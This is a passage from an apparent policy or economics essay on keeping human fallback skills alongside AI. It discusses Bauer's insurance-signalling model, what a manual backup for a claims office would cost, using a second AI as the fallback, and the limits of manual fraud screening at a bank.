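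Insurers are another possibility, because they pay when a client's staff miss an expensive error. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models mathematically what their involvement would achieve. In the model, when AI writes every report, customers can't tell from a report's fluency whether the firm still has people who can catch the AI's mistakes. A firm that has them can show it by promising compensation for mistakes they miss, since it expects to pay less often than a firm that has lost the skill.

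In Bauer's illustrative figures, 15 percent of jobs contain an AI mistake that the customer could prove if the firm's staff missed it. Skilled staff catch 84 percent of these mistakes and unskilled staff 17 percent. A promise to pay €1,000 per missed mistake then costs a skilled firm about €24 a job and an unskilled imitator about €124. This €100 gap can deter the imitator from making the same promise, which makes the promise informative about a firm's skill.

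A firm can promise only as much as it is able to pay, and insurance would seem to solve this. Suppose the firm raises its promise to €10,000 and insures 90 percent of it. If the insurer charges skilled and unskilled firms the same premium, only the uninsured €1,000 costs them different amounts, so the gap is still €100. If the insurer inspects each firm and charges according to its skill, the gap grows to about €1,000, or somewhat more with the insurer's markup. The range of customers for whom one promise can distinguish the two kinds of firm is at most proportional to

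$$W + (1+\lambda)\,qK$$

where $W$ is the firm's own money, $K$ is the insurer's, $\lambda$ is the insurer's markup and $q$ is the chance that an inspection reveals how skilled the firm really is. If the insurer never looks, $q$ is 0 and its money adds nothing to the range, however much there is. It can move the range towards larger jobs, but each promise still distinguishes firms over a range of the same width.

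In the model, an insurer has no reason of its own to inspect firms. Inspections cost money, and if the insurer has been charging every firm the same price, they also end the overpayment it collects from skilled firms. The firms and their customers would gain from inspections, so one of them would have to pay, or a regulator could set a standard for reporting what insurers check. If customers learn the inspection results directly, the promise becomes less useful as a signal, but customers would have the information they wanted.

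This is all theory, and Bauer says none of the figures is an estimate. The main version of the model has only two kinds of firm, each choosing whether to make a single promise. It assumes that nobody minds risk, courts enforce the promise, inspections are unbiased, and insurers turn no applicants away. Even then, another possible outcome is that no firm makes the promise. Bauer proposes a test using the generative AI exclusions that insurers began adding to general liability policies in January 2026, but has not carried it out.

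The model also assumes that an inspection can measure the skill. Bauer envisions insurers checking training logs, drills and staffing rosters. But a firm can have excellent logs and rosters while its staff decide 9 claims a day instead of 12. An insurer would need results from tests of staff working unaided for its inspection to be of much use.

### When a manual fallback is not worth keeping

A manual fallback can be expensive. The claims office would need 37 more people to meet its tolerance by hand. If each costs €50,000 a year and a five-day outage happens once in five years, the office would spend €9.25 million over those five years to keep about 1,665 claims out of the backlog, or more than €5,000 per claim. The extra staff could do other useful work between outages, which would lower the net cost, but the office would almost certainly do better to handle urgent claims first, send some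 claimants a provisional payment and let the rest wait.

Keeping people in practice can also mean giving up the better results that AI produces. In Bauer's earlier model, radiologists must read more than 90% of scans largely unaided to keep their skill. If the AI finds cancers that people miss, no department should read current patients' scans that way. Staff could practise on old scans instead, an option the model doesn't include.

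It is therefore reasonable to let some skills lapse, particularly where a delay does little harm or the organization could relearn the work in time. The organization should not always be the only judge of this, because others may bear the consequences, as claimants do when an insurer decides that late claims are tolerable. In Gan and Gan's model, staff at an organization that pays for all the harm from missed errors catch 50 percent of errors when the automated checker fails. Staff at an organization that pays for only 30 percent of the harm catch 23 percent.

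A second AI may be the better fallback for a short outage, because it can handle all 1,000 claims and its ability does not fade. Gan and Gan accept that an organization may need little or no human reserve if it has a second way of checking, can safely delay the decision or suspend the service, or can get outside experts in time. An auditor should test the second AI as strictly as the staff, by running a day's real claims through it and comparing the decisions. The two systems may fail together, as three AI services did in September 2026, or make the same mistakes because they rely on the same faulty reference material. The choice also depends on whether the office is preparing for an outage or for working without AI.

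For some work, people can't come close to the AI's output. Suppose a bank's AI screens a million card payments a day for fraud, and 50 staff can each check 200. Their manual throughput share is 1 percent, and training them to work twice as fast would raise it to 2 percent. The bank could still use those 10,000 checks on the largest payments, hold back any that look doubtful, and keep fixed rules for screening the rest. Reviewers would also catch more fraud if they accepted more false alarms. More customers would then have their cards refused in shops, which may be acceptable for a few days but not for a year.

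If even a reduced service is impossible, the auditor should record a share of zero. The organization may still be right to use the AI, but it can't count human takeover among its safeguards, and it needs a safe way to stop the service.
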